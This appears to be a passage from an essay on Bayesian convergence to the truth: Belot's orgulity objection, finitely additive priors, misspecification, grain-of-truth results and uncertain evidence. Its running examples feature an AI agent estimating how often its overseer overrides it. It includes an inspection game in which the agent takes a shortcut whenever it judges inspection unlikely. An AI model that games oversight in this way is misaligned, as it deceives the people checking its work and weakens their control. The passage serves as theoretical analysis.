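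Belot calls this *orgulity*, an old word for pride. He notes that the learner is as certain of solving the rational-number problem as of finding a coin's bias, although the first is far harder. Yet it admits that it might fail to learn from the tosses whether the coin is a nickel or a dime, because the tosses give no evidence about that. Belot thinks a theory of rationality should not require certainty of success at a task contrived so that failure is typical.

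### Whether typical failures should worry anyone

Belot uses topology because the spaces of hypotheses that interest him come with a notion of which sequences of hypotheses converge, but without a natural measure of size. Where a natural measure does exist, a set can be topologically negligible, or meagre, and still contain nearly everything according to that measure. Belot points out that the interval from 0 to 1 contains a meagre set whose length is 1.

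Cisewski and colleagues argue that this conflict counts against his objection. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the strong law of large numbers gives probability 1 to a long-run frequency of heads of one half, yet the sequences with that frequency form a meagre set. Anyone who accepts the ordinary model of a fair coin is therefore certain that a topologically typical event will not happen. If this certainty is arrogance, it has little to do with Bayesian updating, because they have it before they see any evidence.

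Cisewski and colleagues attribute to Belot two standards of modesty. The weaker forbids a learner to give probability 1 to any meagre set of observation sequences. The stronger requires the learner to give every such set probability 0. A learner who met the stronger standard would be certain that the frequency of overrides will swing forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1, even after a million tasks with a steady override rate of 5 percent. Cisewski and colleagues conclude that the stronger standard defeats itself, because it replaces one kind of dogmatism with a stranger one.

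This is a strong objection to the second standard, but Belot need not endorse that standard. He needs only the weaker demand that a learner should not be certain of avoiding a typical failure. However, no countably additive prior over endless sequences can fully meet even this demand because, as Belot notes, every such prior gives probability zero to some typical set. He takes this as evidence that every prior has a strong bias which no data can correct. One could equally conclude that topological typicality is a poor guide to what a learner should take seriously, and the example of the fair coin favours this conclusion.

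Belot's notion of typicality is of very little use for finite records. Of all the strings of 100 zeros and ones, about 96 percent contain between 40 and 60 ones. Belot need not accept this count as neutral, because counting strings equally amounts to assuming a fair coin. But his own notion doesn't provide an alternative figure. Every finite record has some continuations on which the learner succeeds and others on which it fails, so no record of 100 tasks, or even a million, is itself an instance of typical failure.

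Cisewski and colleagues propose judging a learner's modesty by whether it can resolve its disagreements with others through shared evidence. If two learners are so dogmatic that no evidence would bring them together, each can mix some of the other's opinion into its own. For example, an agent could give 1 percent of its weight to its designer's prior and keep the rest on its own, while the designer does the same with the agent's prior. Each would then give positive probability to everything the other had thought possible, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem would apply. This is useful for resolving disagreement, but the two would still not reach the truth if neither had considered the true account of the overseer.

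### Huttegger's finite version

Simon Huttegger's *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) answers Belot by turning from endless sequences to arbitrarily large but finite numbers of observations. Nobody ever sees an endless log, so a claim about learning should make sense for records of finite length. Doob's theorem implies such a claim. For any hypothesis H, any margin of error ε and any tolerance δ, there is a number of observations N such that, for every *n* from N onwards,

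P(the posterior for H after *n* observations is more than ε from the truth) < δ,

where "the truth" is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. Here P is again the learner's own prior. The number N depends on that prior as well as on H, ε and δ, and the theorem does not say how large it is.

The agent that wonders whether overrides will stop has, by its own prior, a probability of about 0.999 of being within one percentage point of the truth after 1,000 tasks, and so a chance of about one in a thousand of being further off. This claim is more modest than Doob's, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how large a set of infinite sequences is.

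It also does not answer Glymour and Earman, because the probability of failure is still calculated from the learner's own prior. Suppose the overseer will stop overriding the agent after task 2,000. At task 1,000, the agent will almost certainly be wrongly confident that the overrides will never stop. But it assigned this overseer a prior probability of about one in eight million, so even certain failure in this case adds almost nothing to its overall estimate of failure.

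More generally, if a hypothesis on the agent's list has prior probability *p*, the probability of failure under that hypothesis is less than δ/*p*. This is because *p* times that probability is one of the terms that add up to the overall probability of failure, which is below δ. If δ is 0.001 and *p* is 0.1, the chance of failure is below 1 percent. If *p* is one in a million, the bound is 1,000, which rules out nothing. The learner's confidence in itself therefore implies a finite guarantee under each hypothesis on its list if its prior is bounded, but may not if its prior is merely regular.

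Some finite guarantees do not depend on the learner's opinion. After the override at task 100, the agent's odds that the overrides will stop are 1 to 100. If the overseer is in fact steady, the expected value of these odds stays at 0.01 however many tasks follow, for the same reason that the inverted likelihood ratio in Savage's proof has an expected value of 1. If the odds have a probability *q* of ever reaching 99 to 1, then stopping the process at that moment gives them an expected value of at least 99 × *q*. This cannot exceed 0.01, so *q* is at most 0.01/99, or 1 in 9,900. Jean Ville proved the general inequality in 1939. A steady overseer could produce the log in the table, but is very unlikely to produce even the log's first quiet spell of 111 tasks.

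### Giving up countable additivity

Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 that Bayesians can be humble if they give up countable additivity and keep only finite additivity. A learner can then add up the probabilities of finitely many mutually exclusive events, but not of an infinite series of them. For example, an agent could be certain that its overseer will change habits after some task, yet give probability 0 to the change coming after any particular task. The probabilities for the individual tasks sum to 0, but the agent's probability that the change will happen is 1. Both Bruno de Finetti's theory of subjective probability and Savage's axioms allow this.

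Elga's example is about a coin, but it can be adapted to an overseer. The agent gives probability 0.5 to an overseer who overrides 10 percent of tasks before a change and 90 percent after it, and 0.5 to one who does the reverse. It gives zero probability to the change coming at any particular task. If the agent sees about 10 percent of tasks overridden, it infers that the change is still to come and becomes nearly certain that the long-run frequency will be 90 percent. But if the long-run frequency is actually 10 percent, the agent will eventually see about 10 percent of tasks overridden and become certain of the wrong answer. According to Elga, the agent gives probability 1 to this kind of failure, so it is not certain of success.

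Cisewski and colleagues dispute this reading. After every finite record, the agent gives probability zero to the change having already happened. It therefore never expects to hold a misleading record, and at each stage it remains practically certain that it will identify the long-run frequency correctly. They prefer a variant in which both overseers override half of all tasks before the change. The agent then cannot use the records to tell the overseers apart, and its probability for each stays at one half forever.

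Four of these five authors returned to the question with Ruobin Gong in *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues 2021). They call a sequence *deceptive* for a hypothesis if it leads the learner to become certain of the wrong answer about it. They now class Elga's example as one in which deception has probability 1. They object that this kind of humility is useless to the learner. Certainty of a falsehood looks to the learner exactly like certainty of a truth, so the learner acts the same way in both cases. An agent that at first thought it would probably be deceived, and then became certain that overrides had stopped, would plan as if they had.

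In a milder failure, the posterior might wander without ever coming close to 0 or 1, leaving the learner unsure. Gong and colleagues rank failures by severity, with deception as the worst. On their view, a prior that gives positive probability to failure is not modest if the failure is deceptive.

Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, propose a compromise between Elga and Belot. They call the set of sequences on which a learner fails to reach the truth about a hypothesis the learner's *failure set*. They call a learner reasonably modest if it gives positive probability to every failure set that is topologically typical. One way to build such a learner is to mix an ordinary prior with a finitely additive one that gives every typical set probability 1.

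Gong and colleagues analyze this mixture. If the ordinary prior has a weight of 0.9 and the finitely additive prior a weight of 0.1, the learner begins with a probability of 0.1 that the frequency of overrides oscillates between 0 and 1 in the extreme way described earlier. The finitely additive prior puts all its weight on the finite beginnings of one particular sequence. As soon as the log departs from that sequence, the learner's probability for extreme oscillation drops to zero and stays there, even if the frequency does oscillate.

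Nielsen and Stewart also describe a second construction, which keeps ordinary probabilities for finite records but gives extreme oscillation probability 1, so no record can change the learner's mind about it. Gong and colleagues show that mixing this finitely additive prior with an ordinary one does not help much either. If its weight is again 0.1, the learner's probability for extreme oscillation stays at 0.1 whatever it observes.

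Giving up countable additivity has another drawback. With countable additivity, a learner cannot expect its probability for a claim to rise or fall. Cisewski and colleagues point out that every merely finitely additive prior violates this principle for some claim and some set of possible observations. The learner then knows that its probability for the claim will rise whichever observation it makes. Two such learners can even know in advance that more shared evidence will make them certain of opposite conclusions.

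Dropping the axiom therefore answers Belot's charge that Bayesians must be certain of success. It doesn't give the learner a better chance of finding the truth, and in the examples produced so far it makes learning worse. Savage's theorem for finite lists still holds without it. In his 2015 reply, Brian Weatherson instead gives up the requirement that a learner have a single precise prior, arguing that modesty requires imprecise probabilities.

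### Convergence on every log

One could also try to remove the words "almost surely" from the theorems. In *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity*, Nielsen (2018) asks when a learner's posteriors converge along a particular stream of evidence, without setting aside any exceptions. He calls convergence *deterministic* if the posterior for every event approaches some limit, whether or not that limit is the truth. He proves that, for a learner who conditionalizes on a growing record, this happens exactly when the prior probabilities of the successive records stay above some fixed positive number.

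Ordinary learners fail this condition easily. Suppose an agent is certain that each task independently has a 50 percent chance of an override, and then sees no overrides. Its probability that the first override will fall on an even-numbered task starts at 1/3, rises to 2/3 after one quiet task, returns to 1/3 after two, and keeps alternating. (The arithmetic is the same as in an example of Nielsen's with an infinite list of possibilities.) The probability of *n* quiet tasks in a row is one half to the power *n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

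This agent has the same problem with all the other logs. For any endless log, there is a claim that the actual observations will first depart from it at an even-numbered task. If they never depart from it, the claim is false, but the agent's probability for it alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. This does not contradict Doob's theorem, because the problematic claim changes from log to log, and the theorem implies that the failing logs for any one claim have probability zero.

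Nielsen uses his result to argue for *strong regularity*. A prior is strongly regular if, in any sequence of ever narrower possible events, the probabilities stay above some positive real number. This requirement is severe. Each individual possibility must have a probability of at least 1/*n* for some fixed *n*, and the total cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most *n* possibilities. Infinitesimal probabilities do not remove this limit, because no infinitesimal exceeds a positive real number.

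A bounded prior over override rates does not satisfy strong regularity. An agent that gives probability 0.5 each to override rates of 5 and 9 percent has only two hypotheses, but it considers infinitely many endless logs possible. If the override rate in the log alternated between 4 and 10 percent over ever longer stretches, the agent's posterior would swing between the two hypotheses forever. Savage's theorem shows that such a log is improbable under either hypothesis, but does not rule it out.

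Nielsen's argument for strong regularity assumes that a learner could observe any series of narrowing events, and that a rational learner's probabilities should always settle when its evidence is ideal. He considers the second assumption more controversial, but a reasonable hope. The example above suggests that it is too strong, because an agent can predict its overseer well even if its probability that the log will depart from some arbitrary sequence at an even-numbered task never settles.

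The first assumption is doubtful too. If a learner has a regular prior over a countable list of complete histories, and one of them is the actual history, the probability it gives the record never falls below its prior probability for that history. Its posteriors therefore settle whichever history on the list is actual. They can fail to settle only if the evidence would eventually rule out everything the learner considers possible. Nielsen himself leaves Bayesians to choose between accepting "almost surely", accepting strong regularity, and giving up the claim that convergence makes their opinions objective.

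Huttegger, Sean Walsh and Francesca Zaffora Blando describe the sequences on which the learner succeeds instead of requiring success on all of them. They use the theory of algorithmic randomness, in which a sequence is random relative to a probability measure if it passes every statistical test of a kind that a computer could carry out. For computable priors and suitable classes of hypotheses, the learner converges to the truth on the sequences that are random relative to its own prior. Any sequence on which it fails therefore has some pattern that is extremely improbable under that prior. The result still depends on the prior. It also would not satisfy Belot, because the sequences that are random relative to a fair coin all have a long-run frequency of one half and so form a meagre set.

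### An agent that is certain it will learn

An agent with a countably additive prior must be certain that it will eventually learn any habit of its overseer that could be identified from an endless log. This certainty concerns only the limit, so it need not make the agent reckless. After 111 quiet tasks in the table above, the agent still assigns a 1 percent probability that the overrides have not stopped. Suppose a plan would save one hour if they have stopped and lose 200 hours if they have not. The expected loss is about one hour, so the agent should reject the plan even though it is certain that it will eventually learn the truth.

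The agent's certainty that it will eventually learn the truth affects how it values a safeguard against never learning it. Suppose a designer offered to have a person review the agent's model of its overseer once a year, solely to catch errors that no amount of evidence would correct. The agent would expect no benefit from catching such errors, though it could still value the review as a way to learn sooner.

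The agent's certainty that it will learn gives the designer no evidence that it will, because any agent with a countably additive prior has the same certainty, including the one that was sure of a 5 percent rate. The designer has to ask how the agent would do with the overseers the designer considers likely. If the overseer is steady, then after the override at task 100 the agent in the table has at most a 1 in 9,900 chance of ever becoming 99 percent confident that the overrides will stop. That figure does not apply to an overseer who goes on leave for 111 tasks and then comes back, and neither of the agent's two hypotheses describes that overseer.

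## Truths missing from the prior and evidence that is uncertain

Statisticians call a prior *misspecified* if it omits the process that produces the evidence. For example, an agent's prior can leave out the possibility that its overseer goes on leave and then comes back. The convergence theorems assume that the prior is not misspecified and that the learner is certain of what it has observed. The second assumption may be false if the learner's log is garbled or comes from a source it distrusts.

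### An agent certain of 1 in 100

Suppose an agent is certain that overrides occur independently at a rate of 1 task in 100. Like the earlier agent that was sure of 5 percent, it gives every finite record a positive probability but never changes its forecast. If the overseer actually overrides 1 task in 20, the agent expects about 10 overrides in the first 1,000 tasks but sees about 50.

The agent can calculate that 50 or more overrides had a probability below one in a billion billion. But conditionalization only moves probability between hypotheses, and this agent has just one. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) argue in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that the standard Bayesian picture leaves a learner no room to readjust when its initial assumptions start to look faulty.

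Merging with the truth requires absolute continuity, which fails here because the agent gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of 5 percent.

### What a misspecified learner comes to believe

With more than one hypothesis, a misspecified learner does change its mind, and Savage's calculation shows where it ends up. Suppose the agent considers rates of 1 percent and 10 percent, while the true rate is 5 percent. An override adds ln 10, or 2.303, to the log odds of the higher rate, and a task without one subtracts 0.095. The expected change per task is

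0.05 × 2.303 − 0.95 × 0.095 = 0.025,

so the agent becomes ever more confident of 10 percent. This expected change equals the relative entropy of the truth with respect to the 1 percent hypothesis (0.041) minus its relative entropy with respect to the 10 percent hypothesis (0.017). On any finite list of hypotheses that treat the observations as independent, the posterior therefore concentrates on the one with the smallest relative entropy, if there is a unique one and each hypothesis allows for everything that can happen. Robert Berk proved a more general version in 1966.

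| True rate | Expected change in log odds of 10 percent, per task | Rate the agent settles on | Tasks to 99 percent, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | −0.047 | 1 percent | 97 |
| 3 percent | −0.023 | 1 percent | 197 |
| 5 percent | +0.025 | 10 percent | 187 |
| 20 percent | +0.384 | 10 percent | 12 |

The closest hypothesis in this sense need not be the numerically closest. When the true rate is 5 percent, the agent settles on 10 percent, although 5 is nearer to 1. The table also shows that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The agent becomes confident fastest when the true rate is 20 percent, yet its forecast is then only half the true rate. At a true rate of about 3.97 percent, the two hypotheses tie and the log odds have no drift. The agent then alternates forever between near certainty in one rate and near certainty in the other.

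Giving the agent a hypothesis for every fixed override rate from 0 to 1 would solve this problem but not others. Suppose one task in ten touches live customer data, and the overseer overrides 41 percent of those tasks and 1 percent of the rest. An agent whose hypotheses all ignore the type of task will settle on the average of 5 percent. It will forecast the total number of overrides accurately, but its estimate will be wrong for every task, and furthest off for the tasks the overseer is most likely to override.

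### Why no prior contains every truth

Sterkenburg and de Heide note that no list of hypotheses can be long enough to solve this problem, even in theory, citing Hilary Putnam (1963) and Philip Dawid (1985), among others. A simple version of Putnam's argument uses an overseer who knows the agent's prior. Before each task, the overseer works out the agent's forecast, intervenes if the agent gives an override a probability below one half, and otherwise does nothing.

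At every task, the agent has then given what actually happens a probability of at most one half, so after *n* tasks its probability for the whole record is at most one half to the power *n*. If the agent had given this overseer a positive prior probability *p*, its probability for the record could never fall below *p*, because this overseer is certain to produce that record. But one half to the power *n* eventually falls below any positive *p*, so the agent must have given this overseer a prior probability of zero.

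The overseer who defeats an agent in this way can be very simple. An agent with a uniform prior over fixed rates begins with a forecast of 1/2, so the overseer leaves the first task alone. The forecast drops to 1/3, so the overseer intervenes. That returns the forecast to 1/2, and the overseer again does nothing. The overseer ends up intervening in every second task, the alternating pattern that Lindley said such a learner would miss. Adding "the overseer alternates" to the agent's list would fix this case, but it would also change the agent's forecasts, and a different overseer would defeat the new ones.

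If a program can compute the agent's forecasts, another program can act as the overseer. Any prior that a program can compute therefore leaves out some computable overseer. One can define a prior that includes every computable process, but no program can compute it exactly.

### Adding hypotheses along the way

A real agent might instead start with a short list of hypotheses and add new ones as people think of them. Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that a learner should reserve some probability for a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that none of the hypotheses seriously proposed so far is true. In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea into "open-minded Bayesianism". Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether such a learner still converges to the truth once the true hypothesis is on its list.

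An agent that adds the true hypothesis late still comes to believe it if the agent adds only finitely many hypotheses afterwards, because after the last addition it is an ordinary Bayesian learner with the truth among its hypotheses. The difficulty arises if the agent keeps adding false hypotheses.

In Wenmackers and Romeijn's "silent" version, the agent can give a new hypothesis any posterior probability. Suppose the overseer overrides 10 percent of tasks at random, and the agent already considers the hypothesis that it does. New hypotheses keep arriving, each of which gives an override on the next task a probability of 1, and the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 20 percent when it arrives. The agent's forecast is then at least 20 percent each time, so its forecasts never settle at 10 percent.

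Their "hybrid" version limits the total by making new hypotheses take their *prior* probability from the catch-all. The agent then works out their posteriors from the evidence already in the log. Sterkenburg and de Heide construct a case in which this still fails. Suppose the overseer overrides half of all tasks at random, and the agent has reserved half of its prior for the catch-all. Each new hypothesis gets half of what remains, so the tenth gets only 1/2,048. But someone formulated it after looking at the log, and it fits every past entry perfectly. If all the older hypotheses gave each of the last 20 entries a probability of one half, the new one gains a factor of at least 2^20, or about a million, over all of them together. It therefore starts with odds of about 500 to 1 in its favour, and if it gives an override a probability of 90 percent, the agent will give it about the same. This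 can happen again and again if the gaps between new hypotheses are long enough.

The failure is surprising because the true hypothesis keeps its share of the prior throughout. It happens because the agent made its forecasts from a list of hypotheses that kept changing. The product of these forecasts is the probability that the agent in practice assigned to the log as it unfolded. A hypothesis added later may fit the past perfectly, but it was not used to forecast that past, so its fit does not raise the product. The product can become arbitrarily small compared with the probability that the true hypothesis assigned to the same log.

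Sterkenburg and de Heide's own "forward-looking" version changes one rule, so that the agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did. The hypothesis's posterior on arrival therefore equals its prior, and the tenth new hypothesis in the example enters with a probability of about 1/2,000 instead of odds of 500 to 1.

The total share that newcomers can take is then limited. If the catch-all holds half of the prior, the newcomers together can at most halve the share that the true hypothesis had on the original list. If that share was 0.2, the agent's running product of forecasts never falls below 0.1 times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns to the log. This bound is enough for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to apply to the product, so the agent's forecasts for the next task converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1 according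 to the true hypothesis.

The new rule slows learning because a hypothesis added late gets no credit for explaining earlier data. Suppose the agent that was certain of 1 in 100 follows this rule, and after 1,000 tasks its designer adds the true rate of 1 in 20 with a probability of 0.001. The log already contains overwhelming evidence for the true rate, but the agent ignores that evidence and needs about 279 more tasks on average to become 99 percent confident. That seems a small delay in return for a guarantee.

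The guarantee is also narrower than the one for a fixed list. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove convergence only for the next observation, and leave open whether it extends to the more distant future. Their rule also relies on someone to think of the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide suggest that a formal check for misfit between the data and the current list could show when to look for a new hypothesis.

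### An overseer who adapts to the agent

Overseers respond to the agents they oversee. A person who finds few faults may stop checking closely, and one who catches a shortcut may start inspecting everything. It is hard to construct a list of hypotheses that contains an overseer whose behaviour depends on the agent's own. As we saw, change is not itself an obstacle to learning, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent's hypotheses can describe how other agents learn.

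Game theorists met this problem when they studied players who learn about each other. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that in an infinitely repeated game, players who maximise their expected payoffs come to play a Nash equilibrium, to within some small margin of payoff, if each gives positive prior probability to the strategies that the others actually use. They said that such a prior contains a *grain of truth*. Formally, a prior P contains a grain of the true process H if

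P = a × H + (1 − a) × P′

for some positive number *a* and some other probability measure P′.

The condition that each player's prior contain the other's actual strategy is hard to meet, because each player's best strategy depends on its own prior about the other. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which the condition is met, based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round of this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player thinks the other will cooperate until some fixed round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response to any prior over these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so each player's prior contains the other's actual strategy. The two end up either cooperating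 forever or defecting forever. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

Oversight can create a worse conflict. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut on each task, which saves it one hour if nobody inspects the task and loses it four hours if somebody does. An inspection takes the overseer one hour, and a missed shortcut wastes five hours of the overseer's time. The agent should take the shortcut if it thinks the probability of inspection is below 20 percent. The overseer should inspect if the probability of a shortcut is above 20 percent.

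Now suppose the agent and the overseer have learned to predict each other with near certainty. If the agent is going to take the shortcut, the overseer foresees this and inspects. But the agent foresees the inspection and does not take the shortcut. The overseer foresees that too and does not inspect, so the agent takes the shortcut. Their confident forecasts therefore cannot both be correct. Both players can predict correctly only if the agent takes the shortcut at random with a probability of exactly 20 percent and the overseer inspects at random with the same probability. A player that maximises its expected payoff has no reason to choose that number.

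John Nachbar proved in 1997 that this kind of difficulty arises in a large class of repeated games. If each player's prior covers a sufficiently rich and even-handed set of strategies, a player's best response falls outside the set that its opponent can learn to predict, so the players cannot all optimise and also learn to predict one another. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the resulting *grain of truth problem* as finding a large class of strategies that contains the Bayesian agents whose priors cover that class.

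Leike and colleagues solved a version of the problem with a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above *p*?" The program may itself consult the oracle, which could create a paradox. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then output the less likely one according to the answer. The oracle avoids contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly *p*. In this example, it gives each answer half of the time, so the program outputs 1 half of the time and neither answer is false.

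The class of strategies that programs with such an oracle can carry out contains all computable strategies and the best responses to suitable priors over the class. Neither Putnam's argument nor the paradox applies to this class, because an overseer who asks the oracle for the agent's forecast in order to do the opposite gets a random answer if the forecast is exactly one half. In the inspection game, the oracle can answer at random at the 20 percent threshold, which allows both players to forecast correctly.

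In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter, Leike, Taylor and colleagues reported that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The 2016 paper's convergence result covered agents that use *Thompson sampling*, which pick a hypothesis at random according to their posterior and act for a while as if it were true. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing proof for ordinary Bayesian players in a known repeated game. They also show that such players can arrive at equilibria in which they randomise, although Bayesian decision theory does not require them to.

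*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats the 2025 solution as one for "decoupled" agents, and studies agents that also model themselves. If the agent changes its strategy in response to the overseer, the overseer's best reply may change too, possibly to one that was not among the agent's original hypotheses.

These results show that a prior can contain an adapting overseer without contradiction, but they are of limited use to someone building an agent today. Wyeth and colleagues' strategies are only *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce ever better approximations but cannot determine when one is close enough. The grain of truth may also be tiny. If a hypothesis's prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to describe it, an overseer who takes 1,000 bits to describe starts at about 10^−301. At a relative entropy of 0.041 per task, as for a rate of 1 in 20 against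 1 in 100, the agent would need about 17,000 tasks to consider this overseer as probable as a simpler rival.

### Evidence that the agent doubts

So far the agent has known whether the overseer intervened. Suppose instead a task stops halfway, and the agent cannot tell whether the overseer stopped it or the software crashed. Conditionalization does not cover this case, because it requires the agent to become certain of the evidence.

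Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, which philosophers call *Jeffrey conditioning* or *probability kinematics*. The agent first settles on a new probability for the uncertain event E. It then works out its new probability for any hypothesis H as a weighted average:

new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not-E) × new P(not-E).

Suppose the agent gives equal probability to override rates of 10 percent and 1 percent. We saw earlier that a certain override would raise the probability of the higher rate to 0.909, and a certain absence of one would lower it to 0.476. If the agent is now 70 percent sure that the overseer stopped the task, its new probability is

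0.909 × 0.7 + 0.476 × 0.3 = 0.779.

If the agent were certain of the override, the second term would disappear and the rule would reduce to conditionalization.

The rule is valid only if the experience leaves the probabilities conditional on E and on not-E unchanged, a condition known as *rigidity*. Suppose overseers with the higher intervention rate also tend to leave clearer error messages. The blur itself is then evidence for the lower rate, and the calculation above overstates the probability of the higher one. Stewart and Nielsen mention that one can sometimes recast a Jeffrey update as ordinary conditionalization on a richer set of propositions, such as "the log looks like this", but by a criterion due to Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, this is not always possible.

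When learners share uncertain evidence, whether they come to agree depends on what they share. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, distinguishes *hard* from *soft* Jeffrey shifts. In a hard shift, the evidence fixes the new probability of a proposition E, whatever probability the learner gave it before. In a soft shift, the evidence fixes only how strongly the experience favours E, so the new probability still depends on the old one.

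Suppose one agent expected an override with probability 10 percent and another with probability 1 percent. A hard shift to 70 percent gives both agents the same probability. A soft shift might instead multiply each agent's odds by 21. The first agent's odds would then rise from 1:9 to 21:9, a probability of 70 percent, but the second's would rise only from 1:99 to 21:99, a probability of 17.5 percent. If the agents never get more evidence about what happened to that task, they will disagree about it permanently after the soft shift.

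Huttegger extends the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to hard shifts. As Stewart and Nielsen restate it, his result needs absolute continuity between the priors and three further conditions:

- At each stage, both learners give the same probabilities to the possible pieces of evidence.
- Events with a very small prior probability keep a small probability through all the updates, with one bound that works for every stage.
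- The learner does not expect its future probabilities to be higher or lower, on average, than its present ones.

Conditionalization guarantees the last condition, but Jeffrey conditioning does not. An agent would violate the condition if it became steadily more willing to blame crashes and could have predicted this change.

Huttegger finds that opinions do not, in general, merge under soft shifts. He concludes that consensus nearly always emerges in important special cases, but that we should expect lasting rational disagreement in many others. A common log could therefore be useful in practice. If two agents accept the log's own estimate, such as "70 percent likely to be an override", they undergo hard shifts. If each instead interprets a raw, ambiguous signal in light of its own expectations, their shifts may be soft and so fall outside Huttegger's guarantee.

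### Shared evidence that drives learners apart

Evidence that is certain can also increase disagreement. In a chapter with Rush Stewart, Nielsen gives an example with two learners. One gives some event G a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0.9. Both regard a coin as fair and unrelated to G, so they agree that there is a probability of one half that the coin lands heads if G is true and tails if it is not. If they see the coin land heads, this claim becomes equivalent to G, so the first learner's probability for it drops to 0.1 and the second's rises to 0.9. If they see tails, the first learner's probability rises to 0.9 and the second's drops to 0.1.

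Neither learner has made a mistake. If both give a claim an initial probability strictly between 0 and 1, the same evidence lowers one learner's probability and raises the other's exactly when its likelihood ratio for the claim is below 1 for the first learner and above 1 for the second. Such divergence is common in ordinary life and can be temporary. Agents C and D also moved apart before they converged after seeing their shared log.

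Nielsen and Stewart's stronger result concerns the limit. Given another prior Q, any prior P can be split into a part with weight δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part with weight 1 − δ that assigns probability 1 to an event with probability 0 under Q. Suppose learners with these priors share ever more detailed evidence that would eventually settle every claim they consider, and Q assigns positive probability to every finite record that P does. Then P assigns probability δ to their opinions merging and 1 − δ to the total variation distance between their opinions tending to 1, so it assigns probability 0 to a lasting disagreement of intermediate size.

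Two agents can have very different expectations about whether they will come to agree. Suppose the agent that is certain of 1 in 100 shares a log with a second agent that gives probability 0.3 to a rate of 1 in 100 and 0.7 to a rate of 1 in 20. For the second agent δ is 0.3, so it thinks they will probably end up in total disagreement. The first agent is certain they will come to agree, because it is certain the log will convince the second agent that the rate is 1 in 100.

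Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity. Such a requirement would have to specify a prior with respect to which all the others must be absolutely continuous, and no single prior can fill that role once the space of possibilities is large enough. They also doubt that real communities of inquirers usually satisfy absolute continuity. As before, the objection has less force when a designer chooses both agents' priors.

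In *Probability Theory* (2003), E. T. Jaynes described how the same information can also move people's beliefs further apart when they disagree about how far to trust its source. Suppose an automated checker reports to two agents that a step was faulty. Each agent thinks the checker is either honest and always right, or hostile and always wrong, and treats its honesty as independent of whether the step was faulty.

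| | Trusting agent | Distrustful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that the step was faulty | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Prior probability that the checker is honest | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Probability of a fault after the report | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Probability that the checker is honest after the report | 0.86 | 0.22 |

The last two rows match because the report is true if and only if the checker is honest. The distrustful agent takes the report as a sign that the step was sound, and trusts the checker even less. Both agents have regular priors over all four combinations of a faulty or sound step and an honest or hostile checker. Repeating the report a hundred times would still change nothing, because an honest checker and a hostile one would both repeat it. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem allows this disagreement, since the agents agree about what the checker will say next and nothing in the log settles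 the claim they disagree about.

Reports about other steps could resolve the dispute. If both agents know that one step in ten is faulty, an honest checker will report faults in about 10 percent of steps and a hostile one in about 90 percent. After a few dozen reports, the agents would know which kind of checker they have, and therefore whether the original step was faulty.

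## How much evidence rare interventions require

An agent can identify a hostile checker from a few dozen reports, because honest and hostile checkers report differently on most steps. It needs a far longer log to distinguish an overseer who intervenes once in 10,000 tasks from one who intervenes once in 100,000, because the two behave alike on almost every task. We cannot work out how long that log must be from the prior's regularity alone.

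### No sample size suits every regular prior

Suppose an agent considers a true hypothesis T and a false hypothesis F, and its log has a positive probability under F. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the log in favour of T. L is a finite number, and

posterior odds of T = prior odds of T × L.

For any *m*, however large, if the agent's prior odds for T were below 1/(*m* × L), its posterior odds are below 1/*m*. The prior is still regular because it gives both hypotheses a positive probability. The argument extends to longer lists of hypotheses if the log is consistent with at least one false hypothesis, since an agent can put nearly all of its prior on that one.

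Suppose an agent considers override rates of 10 percent and 1 percent, and sees a log of 1,000 tasks with 100 overrides. The log is about 10^63 times as likely under the higher rate. If the agent gave that rate a prior probability of 10^−70, it would still give it less than one chance in ten million after seeing the log. Savage's theorem applies to this agent, which would reach even odds after about 1,100 tasks on average, but an agent that started at 10^−700 would need about 11,000. For every regular prior over the two rates, some number of tasks is very probably enough, but no single number is enough for all such priors.

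Such small priors can arise without anyone intending them. If the prior probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in its description, a hypothesis only 233 bits long, or about 29 characters of plain text, has a prior probability of about 10^−70.

### What a bounded prior adds

Suppose instead that the agent gives the truth a prior probability of at least ε. Its log odds for the truth against any rival then start no lower than about −ln(1/ε), and each task raises them on average by D, the relative entropy from Savage's proof. To reach odds of K to 1, the agent needs on average at most about

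(ln(1/ε) + ln K) / D

tasks. If there are several rivals, the one with the smallest D usually takes longest to rule out.

As we saw, a very small prior does limited damage, because only its logarithm counts. But D divides the whole expression, and D is tiny when interventions are rare. For a true rate of 1 in 10,000 against a rival of 1 in 100,000, an override adds ln 10, or 2.303, to the log odds, and a task without one subtracts 0.00009. Hence

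D = 0.0001 × 2.303 − 0.9999 × 0.00009 = 0.00014.

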